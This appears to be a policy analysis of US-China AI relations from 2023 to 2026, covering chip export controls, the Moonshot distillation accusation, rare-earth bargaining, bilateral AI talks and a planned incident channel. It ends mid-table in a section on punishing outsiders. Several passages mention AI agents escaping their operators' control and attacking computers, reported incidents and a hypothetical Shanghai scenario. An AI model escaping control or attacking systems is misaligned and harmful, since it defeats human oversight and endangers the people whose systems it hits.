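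Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, explains how the rule works. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that chips will go to a data centre providing more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies based in China or in other countries under an American arms embargo. This limit equals about 760 H100s, far fewer than a company would use to train a leading model. Data centres that pool their work count as one. Data centres already serving Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence or may lose access to future exports.

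The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for American-owned buyers. It formally abolishes most of the Diffusion Rule but keeps the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for AI chips. It took effect on 19 November.

Congress may go further. MacCarthy (2026) reported in *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track* that the Senate's version of the annual defence bill contained three more measures. One would give Congress power over exports of advanced chips, another would make businesses track their chips, and the third would press allies to restrict more chipmaking equipment.

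### Bans on Chinese models

Governments have also restricted Chinese AI. Italy's data protection authority blocked the Chinese company DeepSeek's app in January 2025, and Australia and Taiwan barred it from government devices soon afterwards. In late July 2026, the US Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to stop using DeepSeek, but the order became public only on 19 October, according to TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China*.

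The American ban applies to 102 agencies and also covers other companies' products built on DeepSeek's technology. The stated reason was that sensitive federal data might reach China. Yet ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Hits Back After U.S. Orders Federal Agencies to Ban Chinese AI* (2026) found no public evidence that any agency had been actively using DeepSeek. The ban therefore probably cost DeepSeek little directly, though it may discourage private customers who sell to the government.

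China's commerce ministry still called the measure discriminatory and demanded that Washington revoke it. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reports that the ministry said in the same statement that it hoped Washington would "make good use" of the two countries' AI dialogue. This boycott was mild, and it did not make China abandon talks, the weakest step toward joining an agreement.

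A broader ban would be more serious. Chinese companies release many of their best models as open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. MacCarthy expected the US debate over banning these models to resume, partly because Nvidia, one of the models' leading defenders, was in trouble. A ban could take customers away from the Chinese companies, but it would be hard to enforce against people who already had copies.

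Anthropic's company policy restricts sales in the other direction. The company had already barred customers in China, and in September 2025 it extended the ban to companies anywhere that are majority-owned by entities based in China or other restricted countries. Chhabra explained that Chinese companies had been setting up subsidiaries abroad to use American AI, and that Chinese law could still compel them to share data with the state. He said Anthropic was, to its knowledge, the only leading AI company with such a rule, and he asked Congress and the administration to consider similar restrictions for the whole industry.

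### How a lead might buy time and leverage

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) makes the fullest case for these measures as a route to safety. It compares two imagined futures. In one, Washington closes the gaps in its controls and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028. In the other, Washington leaves the gaps open and Chinese companies catch up.

Part of the argument is that a lead gives companies time to test their models properly, because they feel pressure to release them early when rivals are level. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American research group, adds that companies with a secure lead could move computing power from automated AI research to safety work. To show how a few months can help, its report, with figures as of August 2026, uses the example of Anthropic's Claude Mythos models, which can find weaknesses in software on their own. The institute expected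 Chinese organisations to have widely usable models of similar ability by the end of 2026, which left Americans about four months to repair their systems.

In the favourable scenario of Anthropic's paper, a large lead makes America a more attractive partner, so more countries join the coalition that sets the rules for AI. Washington then gains leverage to "incentivize cooperation from Beijing on critical issues like AI governance". The paper supports safety talks with China and argues that they are most likely to be productive when America is far ahead, but it does not say what Washington would offer or what China would lose by refusing.

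Washington could use its lead in a negotiation by offering China access to chips or models it cannot make for itself, or by offering to slow down. A promise by American companies to hold back is worth more to China the further ahead they are, since without it China faces a rival with much stronger AI. But a large lead also makes a freeze less attractive to China, because the freeze would lock in a bigger disadvantage. Salib's prediction that China will reject permanent second place would apply even more strongly after two years of successful controls.

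The IFP estimates that controls on chipmaking machines give America and its allies a 50- to 100-fold advantage over China in producing AI computing power. But Chinese companies also buy, smuggle and rent chips made elsewhere, so the advantage in computing power that each side can actually use is only about tenfold. The institute attributes a lead of about eight months in AI capabilities to this advantage. Tighter controls might raise the advantage to well over a hundredfold, but this would add only "several months" to the lead.

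By one industry estimate, stopping Chinese companies from training on the outputs of American models might add another seven months to the lead. The institute's best case is a lead of more than two years. Eight months plus seven makes 15, so tighter chip and machine controls and any other measures would have to add at least nine more. That is possible, but nearly everything would have to work.

### Does the embargo make China self-sufficient?

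MacCarthy thinks the controls are outdated. He says China's authorities do not want American chips in their AI systems because Washington could cut off the supply at any time. They are encouraging Huawei and other local suppliers, and would rather accept chips that are temporarily worse than Nvidia's for training AI than depend permanently on American ones. He concludes that the controls only help the government's push for self-sufficiency.

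Beijing's behaviour in 2025 gives this some support. After Washington again allowed Nvidia to sell its H20 chip to China, Chinese regulators summoned the company over alleged security risks in the chip and discouraged companies from buying it. Beijing would not have done this if it only wanted as many American chips as possible.

Anthropic replies that China's main programmes for building a chip industry, such as Made in China 2025, began years before the controls. It also quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of supplying restricted American chips "huge, really huge" and dismissed the worry that imports would slow China's efforts to make its own chips.

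The two accounts partly describe different groups, since the Chinese state wants independence and Chinese AI companies want the best chips they can get this year. If China would have built its own industry anyway, as Anthropic's point about timing suggests, the controls are not to blame for the attempt, but American leverage would still run out when the attempt succeeded. If MacCarthy is right that Beijing does not want American chips, an offer to sell them would win few concessions, and the controls were never much use in a negotiation.

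China is still far from making enough chips to replace those it cannot buy. Anthropic cites an analysis of company plans in which Huawei produces 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The percentage can fall without Huawei producing less, because Nvidia's output is growing. Chhabra testified that the best American designs were also around four times as capable as the best chips made in China. Electricity is not the obstacle, since by his figures China added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over ten times as much as the United States.

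China could still weaken the embargo without matching Nvidia. If a Chinese company can use Huawei chips to answer users' questions, it can save its scarce Nvidia chips for training new models.

The gap between the models is much smaller than the gap in computing power. In May Anthropic estimated that American models were at least several months ahead of China's best, though it called such estimates uncertain. In August the IFP estimated a lead of eight months, which is still short of the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for.

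These figures do not show whether the embargo works. Critics can argue that four years of controls have produced a lead of only about eight months, while supporters can reply that the lead would be longer if the controls did not leak. Deciding between these views requires knowing how much of China's progress came from American chips and models.

### Smuggling and the Moonshot accusation

American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China, according to Anthropic. Anthropic also cites reports that DeepSeek trained a model on banned chips, and that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models in data centres in Southeast Asia. ABC News reported that the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and that Nvidia put it on its "no sell" list in June 2025.

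The best-known allegation concerns Kimi K3, a model by the Chinese company Moonshot that surprised Silicon Valley in July 2026. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, accused Moonshot of using banned chips and American models to build it. *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) identified the American model as Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful.

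Kratsios said that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip, and had used more of these chips in Thailand. He also said it ran a "sophisticated internal platform" for distilling American models on a large scale and switched its methods of access to avoid detection. He accepted that distillation can be legitimate but objected to doing it covertly. ChinaTechNews reported that neither Nvidia nor Moonshot responded to requests for comment.

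It is unclear whether Moonshot broke the export rules, as he claims. Buying the servers would have violated the ban on selling Blackwell chips to Chinese companies, but renting them in Thailand may have been legal. Anthropic, which strongly favours tighter controls, had written in May that export law did not cover remote access, and the IFP lists legal access through cloud services as one of the main gaps. The November rule included claims about the legality of earlier rentals, which Morrison Foerster calls contestable.

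If the accusation is true, it helps explain how a Chinese company got so close with so little computing power of its own. It would also mean that the eight-month gap reflects a leaky embargo, and that a tighter embargo might widen the gap. But the claim comes from an official of a rival government, and Moonshot competes for customers with the company whose model it allegedly copied.

American lawmakers were discussing punishment for copying before July. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had unanimously approved a bill against distillation, and Anthropic wanted Congress to state plainly that distillation attacks are illegal. In October the Chinese commerce ministry protested against American sanctions on Chinese companies over alleged theft of trade secrets. Xinhua's report of the protest does not connect the sanctions with Moonshot.

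The threat behind the July accusation was also only loosely connected to AI safety. Washington wanted Chinese companies to stop taking American technology, but a company could stop entirely and still build a dangerous model.

### What China won with rare earths

In 2025 China used America's dependence on its rare earths as leverage. It refines about nine-tenths of the world's supply of these metals, which go into the magnets in cars, missiles and many electronic devices. In April, after Trump sharply raised tariffs, China began to require export licences for seven of them. Some car factories ran short of magnets within two months.

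The United States put pressure on China in return. In late May it barred American companies from selling chip-design software to Chinese customers. It lifted that ban in early July in exchange for China's agreement to approve more rare-earth exports. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that the decision to allow H20 sales again was part of the same negotiations.

A second round began in September, when Washington extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by firms already on it. On 9 October China announced much wider controls, which added five more rare earths and covered some foreign-made goods containing Chinese material, much as the foreign direct product rule covers foreign-made chips. China also said it would review case by case any request to use the materials for advanced chips or for AI with possible military uses. Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff.

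Trump and Xi met in South Korea on 30 October. According to a White House fact sheet, China suspended the October controls and America suspended its new ownership rule, each for a year. America also cut one of its tariffs on Chinese goods from 20% to 10%. China kept its April licensing system, so it could still restrict supplies again.

A month later, Chhabra warned that China wanted to trap America in this kind of exchange, in which America supplies its most advanced technology and China issues licences for basic materials. He said even that arrangement would last only until China could make the technology itself.

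The episode is good evidence that pressure can move a great power, in this case the United States. China's penalties hurt quickly, and Beijing eased them when Washington made concessions. Trump's desire for a trade deal and Nvidia's lobbying to sell the H20 also contributed. The concessions were easy to reverse, and neither government had to admit inspectors, so the episode is better evidence about trade bargaining than about whether a country would accept verified limits on its AI.

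Chip controls seem to have a drawback beyond the sales that American companies lose. Each new restriction gives China a reason to limit exports of rare earths, and Washington has already shown that it will relax some controls in response. China can also restrict exports of its own AI technology. In 2020 it added content-recommendation algorithms to the technologies that need an export licence, which gave it a say in any sale of TikTok.

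China's commerce ministry responded to the November 2026 rule with another threat, promising countermeasures if Washington persisted, but it also asked Washington to return to consultation, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Fear of such a reaction may already have slowed enforcement. ABC News reported that Trump suggested Lutnick had delayed action against Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China.

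### Could China end the controls by joining?

For the embargo to work as a conditional penalty, Beijing would need to know which safety commitment would end it. There is no public sign that Washington has ever named one. In September 2022, weeks before the first big round of controls, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said America must keep "as large of a lead as possible". Chhabra used the same phrase three years later, and said the main question was how to keep China behind for as long as possible. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security said the November 2026 rule was meant to prevent companies from getting round existing restrictions (BIS, 2026). It mentioned nothing China could do to have the rule withdrawn.

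The US government has been willing to relax parts of the embargo in exchange for things other than AI safety commitments. It allowed Nvidia to sell the H20 to China during a negotiation over rare earths, and later asked the company for 15% of the revenue. For the H200 it asked for 25%. Neither deal required anything of China's AI developers. Officials may have privately made an offer involving safety, but so far neither government has acted in a way that suggests they did.

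The embargo therefore resembles the penalty in the earlier worked example that gave the rival no new reason to join because it applied either way. Nobody told China that accepting binding limits would bring relief from the controls, so its failure to accept them is poor evidence that pressure fails, and its willingness to talk while the controls tightened is equally poor evidence that pressure works. The four years do test denial, the attempt to keep a rival weaker. Denial has probably left China with far less computing power than it would otherwise have, but with models only months behind.

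It would be difficult to turn the embargo into a penalty that Washington lifts if China joins a safety agreement. Washington also justifies the controls by the dangers of Chinese military AI and surveillance, which a safety agreement would not remove. If Washington lifted the controls anyway, China could use the chips to catch up, which would seriously hurt the United States if the agreement later collapsed. Licensing a limited number of chips for data centres open to inspection might be safer, but Beijing might find that offer too small to justify the inspections.

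Denying China chips can also conflict with verifying an agreement. The IFP wants American officials to keep a register of who has AI chips and to require technology that confirms where each chip is, and it notes that this information would help to check an agreement. This works best when most of the world's AI chips are American designs. An American register would not cover data centres that China fills with Huawei chips, so if MacCarthy is right about self-sufficiency, the controls are making a future agreement harder to check.

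Beijing would also have to believe that any relief from the controls would last. The November rule came out on the day Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reported that China's foreign ministry said the rule went against understandings the two sides had already reached. Whether or not that complaint is fair, officials who believe it have less reason to accept limits on China's AI in exchange for an American promise to lift the controls.

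## Talks between the United States and China on AI, 2023 to 2026

The two governments have talked about AI despite the chip controls. Officials met under both President Biden and President Trump, sometimes within days of a new American penalty. The furthest they have got is a plan, announced in September 2026, to warn each other of AI incidents, and neither side has accepted a binding limit.

| Meeting | Outcome on AI | Step of joining | What came just before |
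|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | A declaration by 28 countries and the EU | signing a statement | tighter chip controls; a British invitation |
| Geneva, May 2024 | An exchange of views | talking | new American tariffs |
| Lima, November 2024 | Agreement that humans decide on using nuclear weapons | signing a statement | American limits on investment in Chinese AI |
| Beijing, May 2026 | A plan for a dialogue | talking | a trade truce; permission to sell China the H200 chip |
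| Washington, September 2026 | A plan for an incident channel and more talks | towards sharing warnings | a longer truce; AI incidents over the summer |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Agreement on humans in military decisions, by the American account | a statement at most | new limits on renting chips |

### Bletchley and Geneva

Britain invited China to the first global AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park, which angered some members of the governing Conservative Party. Liz Truss, a former prime minister, asked her successor, Rishi Sunak, to withdraw the invitation. She argued that Beijing saw AI as a means of state control and could not be trusted. Sunak replied that a serious strategy for AI had to at least try to include all the leading AI powers.

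Rishi Sunak invited China to only part of the Bletchley summit. China's vice-minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, attended the first day, and China signed the Bletchley Declaration alongside the United States. On the second day, a smaller group of governments, without China, agreed with leading companies that governments should help test new models before release.

About two weeks before the Bletchley summit, Washington tightened its chip controls. The next day Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative, which called for AI to remain under human control and objected to exclusive groups that hold back other countries' AI. China still attended the summit and signed. But it gave up almost nothing by signing, and attending gave it the kind of recognition Xi had asked for in his initiative. An invitation was enough to get China to sign a statement of principles, and nobody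 at Bletchley tried to get more than that.

Two weeks later Biden and Xi met near San Francisco and agreed that their governments should talk about AI. Shanghai's Fudan University traces the official dialogue to that meeting. AI was a minor item on the agenda. Yukon Huang, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2023), thought the White House most valued China's promise to curb trade in fentanyl ingredients and the return of talks between the two militaries.

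The AI talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra, then a White House official and later Anthropic's head of national security, co-led the American delegation. The two delegations came for different purposes, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. China's foreign ministry put its department for North America and Oceania in charge, with the technical ministries in support, and treated the talks mainly as a way to steady relations with Washington. The National Security Council and the State Department led for the Americans, who were more interested in national security and governing the technology.

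In separate statements after the meeting, the Americans said they had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese said they had protested against American restrictions on their AI industry. On the day of the meeting, Biden announced higher tariffs on Chinese goods, including a doubling of the rate on semiconductors to 50%. A week earlier, his administration had cancelled some licences to sell chips to Huawei. The meeting, which the two presidents had arranged six months before, went ahead despite both measures, but the governments did not set a date for a second meeting.

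### A statement on nuclear weapons, then a halt

On 16 November 2024, at a summit in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and said that both countries should develop military AI prudently. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar pledge about nuclear weapons in 2022. In September 2024, China had declined to endorse a declaration on military AI that about 60 countries supported at a conference in Seoul.

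Three weeks before Lima, the US Treasury had completed rules against American investment in some Chinese AI, chip and quantum computing companies. There is no public sign that Biden offered to relax them in return for the statement, or that Xi asked him to. A simpler explanation is that neither leader wanted a machine to be able to start a nuclear war, so each promised what he already intended to do. The statement provided no way to verify compliance. An inspector would have had to examine a nuclear command system, which is among the last things either country would show the other.

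Two weeks after the Lima meeting, the Biden administration restricted the sale of fast memory chips to China. It left office in January 2025 without holding another round of the Geneva talks, and for the next year the two governments focused on tariffs and rare earths. The confrontation may not have caused the halt, since the Geneva talks had already stalled while Biden was in office. The new administration also had little interest in AI safety and might not have resumed the talks even without a trade war.

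Unofficial contacts continued. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy reported in *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* that participants had discussed AI and nuclear weapons, building on the presidents' agreement in Lima. These meetings produce no binding commitments, but they keep specialists in the two countries in touch, and officials can use their work when official talks resume.

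When Xi met Trump in South Korea on 30 October 2025, he listed AI among the subjects on which the two countries could cooperate, along with telecoms fraud, money laundering and infectious disease (Fortune, 2025). The terms that the White House published in *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) covered other subjects, including fentanyl, rare earths and Chinese retaliation against American chip companies. AI did not become a separate item in the talks until more than six months later.

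### The Beijing summit of May 2026

Trump's state visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026 was the first by an American president in almost nine years. By then the trade truce had lasted six months and Washington had agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China. Fudan University wrote that, before the visit, the American side hoped to launch a dialogue and set up a formal means of communication on AI. China's foreign ministry said only that the two sides were discussing arrangements for the trip.

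Four days after Trump left, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun confirmed that the two leaders had agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) gives no date, agenda or list of participants. Specialists whom Stanford University's DigiChina project consulted for *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were unsure how much the new channels would achieve. The summit had brought the two countries back to the weakest step of joining after two years without official AI talks.

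The atmosphere in Washington was much less friendly than the ceremonies in Beijing. Two days before Trump landed, federal prosecutors unsealed charges accusing the mayor of a California city of acting as an illegal Chinese agent, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). Officials also leaked reports that China was exploiting the American war with Iran and that Chinese companies were negotiating secret arms sales to Tehran. Xi warned Trump that mishandling Taiwan could create an extremely dangerous situation, but still agreed to the AI talks. Officials below the president who portray a rival as an enemy seem to matter less when the president himself is plainly friendly.

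### The September agreement

AI safety had become a public issue in the United States by mid-September, after the attacks by OpenAI's agents and Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown. On 16 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Washington was open to discussing dangers that both countries faced, according to Curi and Caputo's *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York that weekend. eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026) reported that their teams discussed a channel for raising concerns about AI.

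At a briefing, China's commerce ministry described this as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Trade officials had therefore taken over a subject that diplomats and security officials had handled in Geneva.

Xi was at the White House later that week. The two governments described the outcome in almost the same words, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets side by side:

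- The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on "risks and benefits". It said that "the next exchange will occur by November 2026". The countries had also agreed "to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents".
- China's State Council announced an "AI Dialogue" with the same purpose. It said that the next exchange would take place "in November 2026", and that the two countries would set up the same kind of channel "for AI incidents".

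Neither passage limits what companies or governments may build, and neither provides for inspections. The name was also unsettled. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI and that the White House said both sides had agreed to use it. The Chinese statement does not use the term.

Alongside the AI agreement, the leaders extended the trade truce by two months, and China promised to buy American coal. Wu reported that the two militaries would sign a memorandum on crisis communications. Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, thought such working groups and crisis channels could make the calm between the two countries less dependent on their leaders. *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026) was less hopeful about the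 truce, noting that the short extension left tariffs, rare earths and technology restrictions for the next round of talks, and that American officials said China was still delivering too few rare earths.

Pressure also continued, but the September statements do not link the incident channel to the chip controls or to the July accusation against Moonshot.

### What an incident channel would have to do

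People have compared the planned channel to the telephone hotline of the Cold War, but it would carry a different kind of message, such as a warning that AI agents have escaped their operators' control. Suppose a swarm of agents belonging to an American company escaped and attacked computers in Shanghai. Chinese officials would have to decide quickly whether the attack was an accident or an American operation. A prompt warning from Washington could prevent retaliation and include technical details that help to stop the agents.

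That only works if the company tells its government, the government passes the news on, and the other side believes it. A company may stay silent for fear of lawsuits, and officials may withhold the news so that a rival doesn't learn about a weakness in American systems. The other side may doubt what it is told, because a government that had ordered an attack would also call it an accident.

The two governments have settled very little of this in public. Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel and what each side would have to report. In November Bessent said that either side should be able to send prompt warnings about its models. The governments still had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

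The best guide to what Beijing wanted to negotiate is *What the November AI dialogue will discuss*, by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account run by China's state broadcaster. Someone involved in the talks on the Chinese side told Yuyuan Tantian that September had been too rushed for detail, so the governments planned to take up specific problems in November. One was to agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. Another was to decide which incidents each side must report, how soon and with what information, and what should happen if a side fails to report one.

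Consequences for failing to report would turn a voluntary channel into something closer to a binding commitment, although it still would not restrict the AI itself. The agreement would also need some verification, because one government cannot complain about an incident that the other has hidden unless it can find out about it.

In *Before the first AI crisis* (2026), Kelly, Mishra and Murphy of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American research group, argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before a crisis. Using a channel for small incidents would build that habit and teach officials whom to call and how far to trust the answer. An unused channel might be of little help if a dangerous model escaped.

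### Shenzhen, and the November dialogue

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November at an Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Nine days earlier, Bessent had said the meeting would advance the new dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release. He also warned his audience to have no illusions about the two countries' differences.

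Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' access to advanced chips in foreign data centres. No one said the rule was meant to win concessions on AI safety. China's foreign ministry protested, but Xi nevertheless went to the airport to greet Trump, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

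According to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed that a human should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not launch major military operations on its own. He called this one of the trip's main achievements in an interview reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The agreement would extend the Lima statement from nuclear weapons to war in general.

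The Chinese account is less detailed. Xiong (2026), in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, reports Xi as saying that the two countries should coordinate against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control. The article mentions no agreement on military decisions. Xi may have accepted the principle in conversation without wanting to publish it, or Bessent may have presented a general remark as a commitment. Either way, the word "involved" is broad enough to include an officer who has ten seconds to approve a list of targets that an AI has drawn up.

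It is unclear whether the dialogue promised for November took place. On 17 November, EconoTimes described it as still to come. On 24 November, five days after the leaders had met, Gilad Abiri still referred to it in the Chinese news outlet Caixin as scheduled for that month. The leaders discussed AI in Shenzhen, but their meeting lasted about an hour and also covered trade, Taiwan and drugs, so it could hardly have settled the definitions and reporting rules that the Chinese side had wanted to work on. No results from a separate session have been published, and neither government has announced that the incident channel is working. Officials may still have met and made progress privately.

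An incident channel is used only after something has gone wrong, so Abiri argued that the talks should next cover what developers must do before they release a powerful system. Bessent's plan to compare testing methods comes close to this, but it would not commit anyone to using them.

### Why the talks reopened in 2026

Warmer relations are the most obvious explanation for the timing. The trade truce came first, then the friendly visit to Beijing, and then the AI dialogue. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) argued that China was facing economic problems at home and wanted to extend the truce and head off new tariffs and export controls. Talks on AI were an easy way to help keep relations friendly. Geopolitechs describes a similar attitude among the Chinese delegates of 2024, who saw the dialogue as a "cooperation pillar", much as earlier officials had seen climate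 talks.

However, warmer relations do not explain what the two sides chose to discuss. In May they agreed to a dialogue on AI in general. By September they wanted a channel for incidents, and relations had not warmed enough over the summer to account for the change.

Alarm is a better explanation for that change. The attacks by OpenAI's agents and the warnings from AI companies came between the two summits. In the week of the September summit, OpenAI called on governments to set up secure channels for sharing news of threats, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), and Sam Altman briefed the UN Security Council. Yuyuan Tantian's discussion of the November agenda specifically mentions models escaping control.

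The alarm is easy to overstate, and it may have been strongest among the officials and advisers who prepared the summit. *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) notes that Trump had repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity. Xi sounded more concerned when he said at the White House in September that AI must always remain under human control. But his 2023 initiative had used almost the same words, so the remark is poor evidence that the summer's events had changed his mind.

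Leverage from the chip controls does not clearly explain why China agreed to talk about AI. CSIS's account gives the idea some support, since a government that fears new controls has a reason to stay on good terms with its rival. But that is a fear of future penalties, and it would explain Chinese friendliness on almost any subject. The existing controls had been in force since 2022, during both the Geneva talks and the two years without talks. Washington loosened them before the May summit and tightened them before Shenzhen, and Xi was willing to discuss AI both times. He had also listed AI as a subject for cooperation in October 2025, before Washington approved the H200.

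The H200 has also been a weak inducement. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had placed few orders for it because they were trying to build up their own supply of chips.

The truce probably explains why the governments could talk again, and the summer's incidents probably explain why they talked about a warning line. Leverage from chips explains the least. The truce expires on 10 January 2027, which may soon provide a better test of these explanations. If the truce collapses but the two sides keep building the warning line, shared fear of AI will look more important than it does now. If Beijing drops both, the talks were mostly a by-product of good relations.

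### Is it worth talking without trust?

Scott Singer, an analyst at the Carnegie Endowment, argues for narrow cooperation that does not depend on trust. The agreements so far have been of this kind. Under the Lima statement, each leader only had to keep a power he had no wish to give up. An incident channel can help two governments that expect the worst of each other, since they are the most likely to mistake an accident for an attack. But this approach may never get beyond steps that require little sacrifice, because neither rival will slow its best companies down unless it can see the other doing the same.

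James Palmer, who writes about China for *Foreign Policy*, has doubts about cooperation. Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, told ABC News that both governments want to avoid a catastrophe, but that bold joint action is very difficult because both have said how much AI matters to their global competition. Other analysts who spoke to ABC News thought modest steps might lead to deeper ties as the technology spreads. The record so far fits the doubters' view better. In three years the two governments have moved from signing a declaration to planning a hotline, while AI models have become far more powerful.

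The Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke wants the governments to keep AI safety apart from trade, but they currently combine the two. The US Treasury Secretary is the leading American voice on the dialogue, and its first session took place inside the trade consultations. China has cut off unrelated talks to punish Washington before. It suspended talks on climate change and cancelled several military ones in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. If the incident channel is negotiated together with soybeans and tariffs, a trade dispute could shut it down when relations are worst and a warning matters most.

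The link to trade has some merit, though. Bessent and He Lifeng meet often because of trade, and their leaders listen to them. The Geneva talks had no such connection and lapsed after a single session. Trade talks may be useful for starting a safety channel but unsuitable for maintaining it. Once the channel exists, the two sides could hand it to technical staff with orders to keep it open whatever happens to tariffs.

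Chinese commentators who see American talk of safety as a way to hold China back can also point to the history of these meetings. Britain left China out of the second day at Bletchley. In Geneva the Americans wanted to discuss Chinese misuse of AI while restricting China's supply of chips. When Bessent announced the agreement on military AI in an interview, he also said that American companies had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. A Chinese reader could easily conclude that Washington sees Chinese AI as the risk and safety talks as a way to manage it.

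Yet Beijing has kept asking for such talks. After the September summit, it called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, 2026, *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*). Yuyuan Tantian's list for November also included a wider framework in which China participates fully and more countries are heard. Chinese officials seem to object mainly to rules that others have written. This leaves room for an agreement, but Beijing may also prefer large, slow forums because they are unlikely to constrain it soon.

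### Washington also has to be persuaded

The United States has often been more openly reluctant than China to join an agreement, though people debating how to bring rivals into one usually treat China as the reluctant party. At an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, China signed the closing statement, but the United States and Britain refused. That September, White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios told the UN Security Council that his government rejected centralised international control of AI.

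Trump has held this position even while agreeing to talks. At the September summit he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, The Straits Times reported. In Shenzhen he opposed global regulation that might constrain AI, while Xi called for coordination on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

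Xi's more diplomatic tone doesn't prove that he would accept more limits than Trump would. A country that is behind loses little by praising restraint, and China might object to a freeze that preserved the American lead. Trump's refusal means that China doesn't have to show how much it would accept.

The current lack of an agreement that limits AI also restricts what pressure on China can achieve, because China can't be penalized for staying out of an agreement that doesn't exist. Washington would first have to decide which limits it was willing to accept itself.

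### The Manchester Compact

Britain hopes to get both countries to sign a broader agreement. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on governments to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon start to improve itself without human direction. Britain will lead the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027, and will use that position to seek a "Manchester Compact" that would cover human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and the beneficial use of AI. The UK Prime Minister's Office set out the plan in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

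Sunak had to decide whether to invite China to Bletchley. Burnham does not face that choice, because China and the United States both belong to the G20. But G20 leaders normally adopt texts by consensus, so either country can weaken the compact by objecting. The part on human control should be the easiest to agree on, since Xi has called for human control for years and Bessent says Trump accepts it for military decisions. A duty to disclose incidents would extend the American-Chinese channel to other countries, if that channel exists by then. Independent checks could allow the compact to include verified limits, but only if governments give the checkers access and agree on limits for them to check. Trump rejected such limits in Shenzhen less than two weeks before Burnham spoke.

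Burnham also wants international principles to come before a British AI law, as Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). In September, a parliamentary committee had called for such a law. British companies may therefore not learn what their own government will require until Washington and Beijing agree.

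## Proposals to punish states that stay outside an AI agreement

No AI agreement that governments have signed or planned would punish a country for refusing to join, but researchers have proposed arrangements that would. The mildest would cut outsiders off from trade in AI goods. A stricter one would deny them advanced chips and, as a last resort, allow attacks on their data centres. In the harshest, countries would threaten to sabotage any rival project they considered too dangerous, with or without a treaty.

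The United States punishes China with a chip embargo but has not named a commitment that would end it. These proposals are meant to fill that gap, with varying success.

| | Certification | Ban on superintelligence | Threatened sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | An international body audits each country, and members then restrict trade | A council of the United States and China sets policy, but any member may use force | Any rival state |
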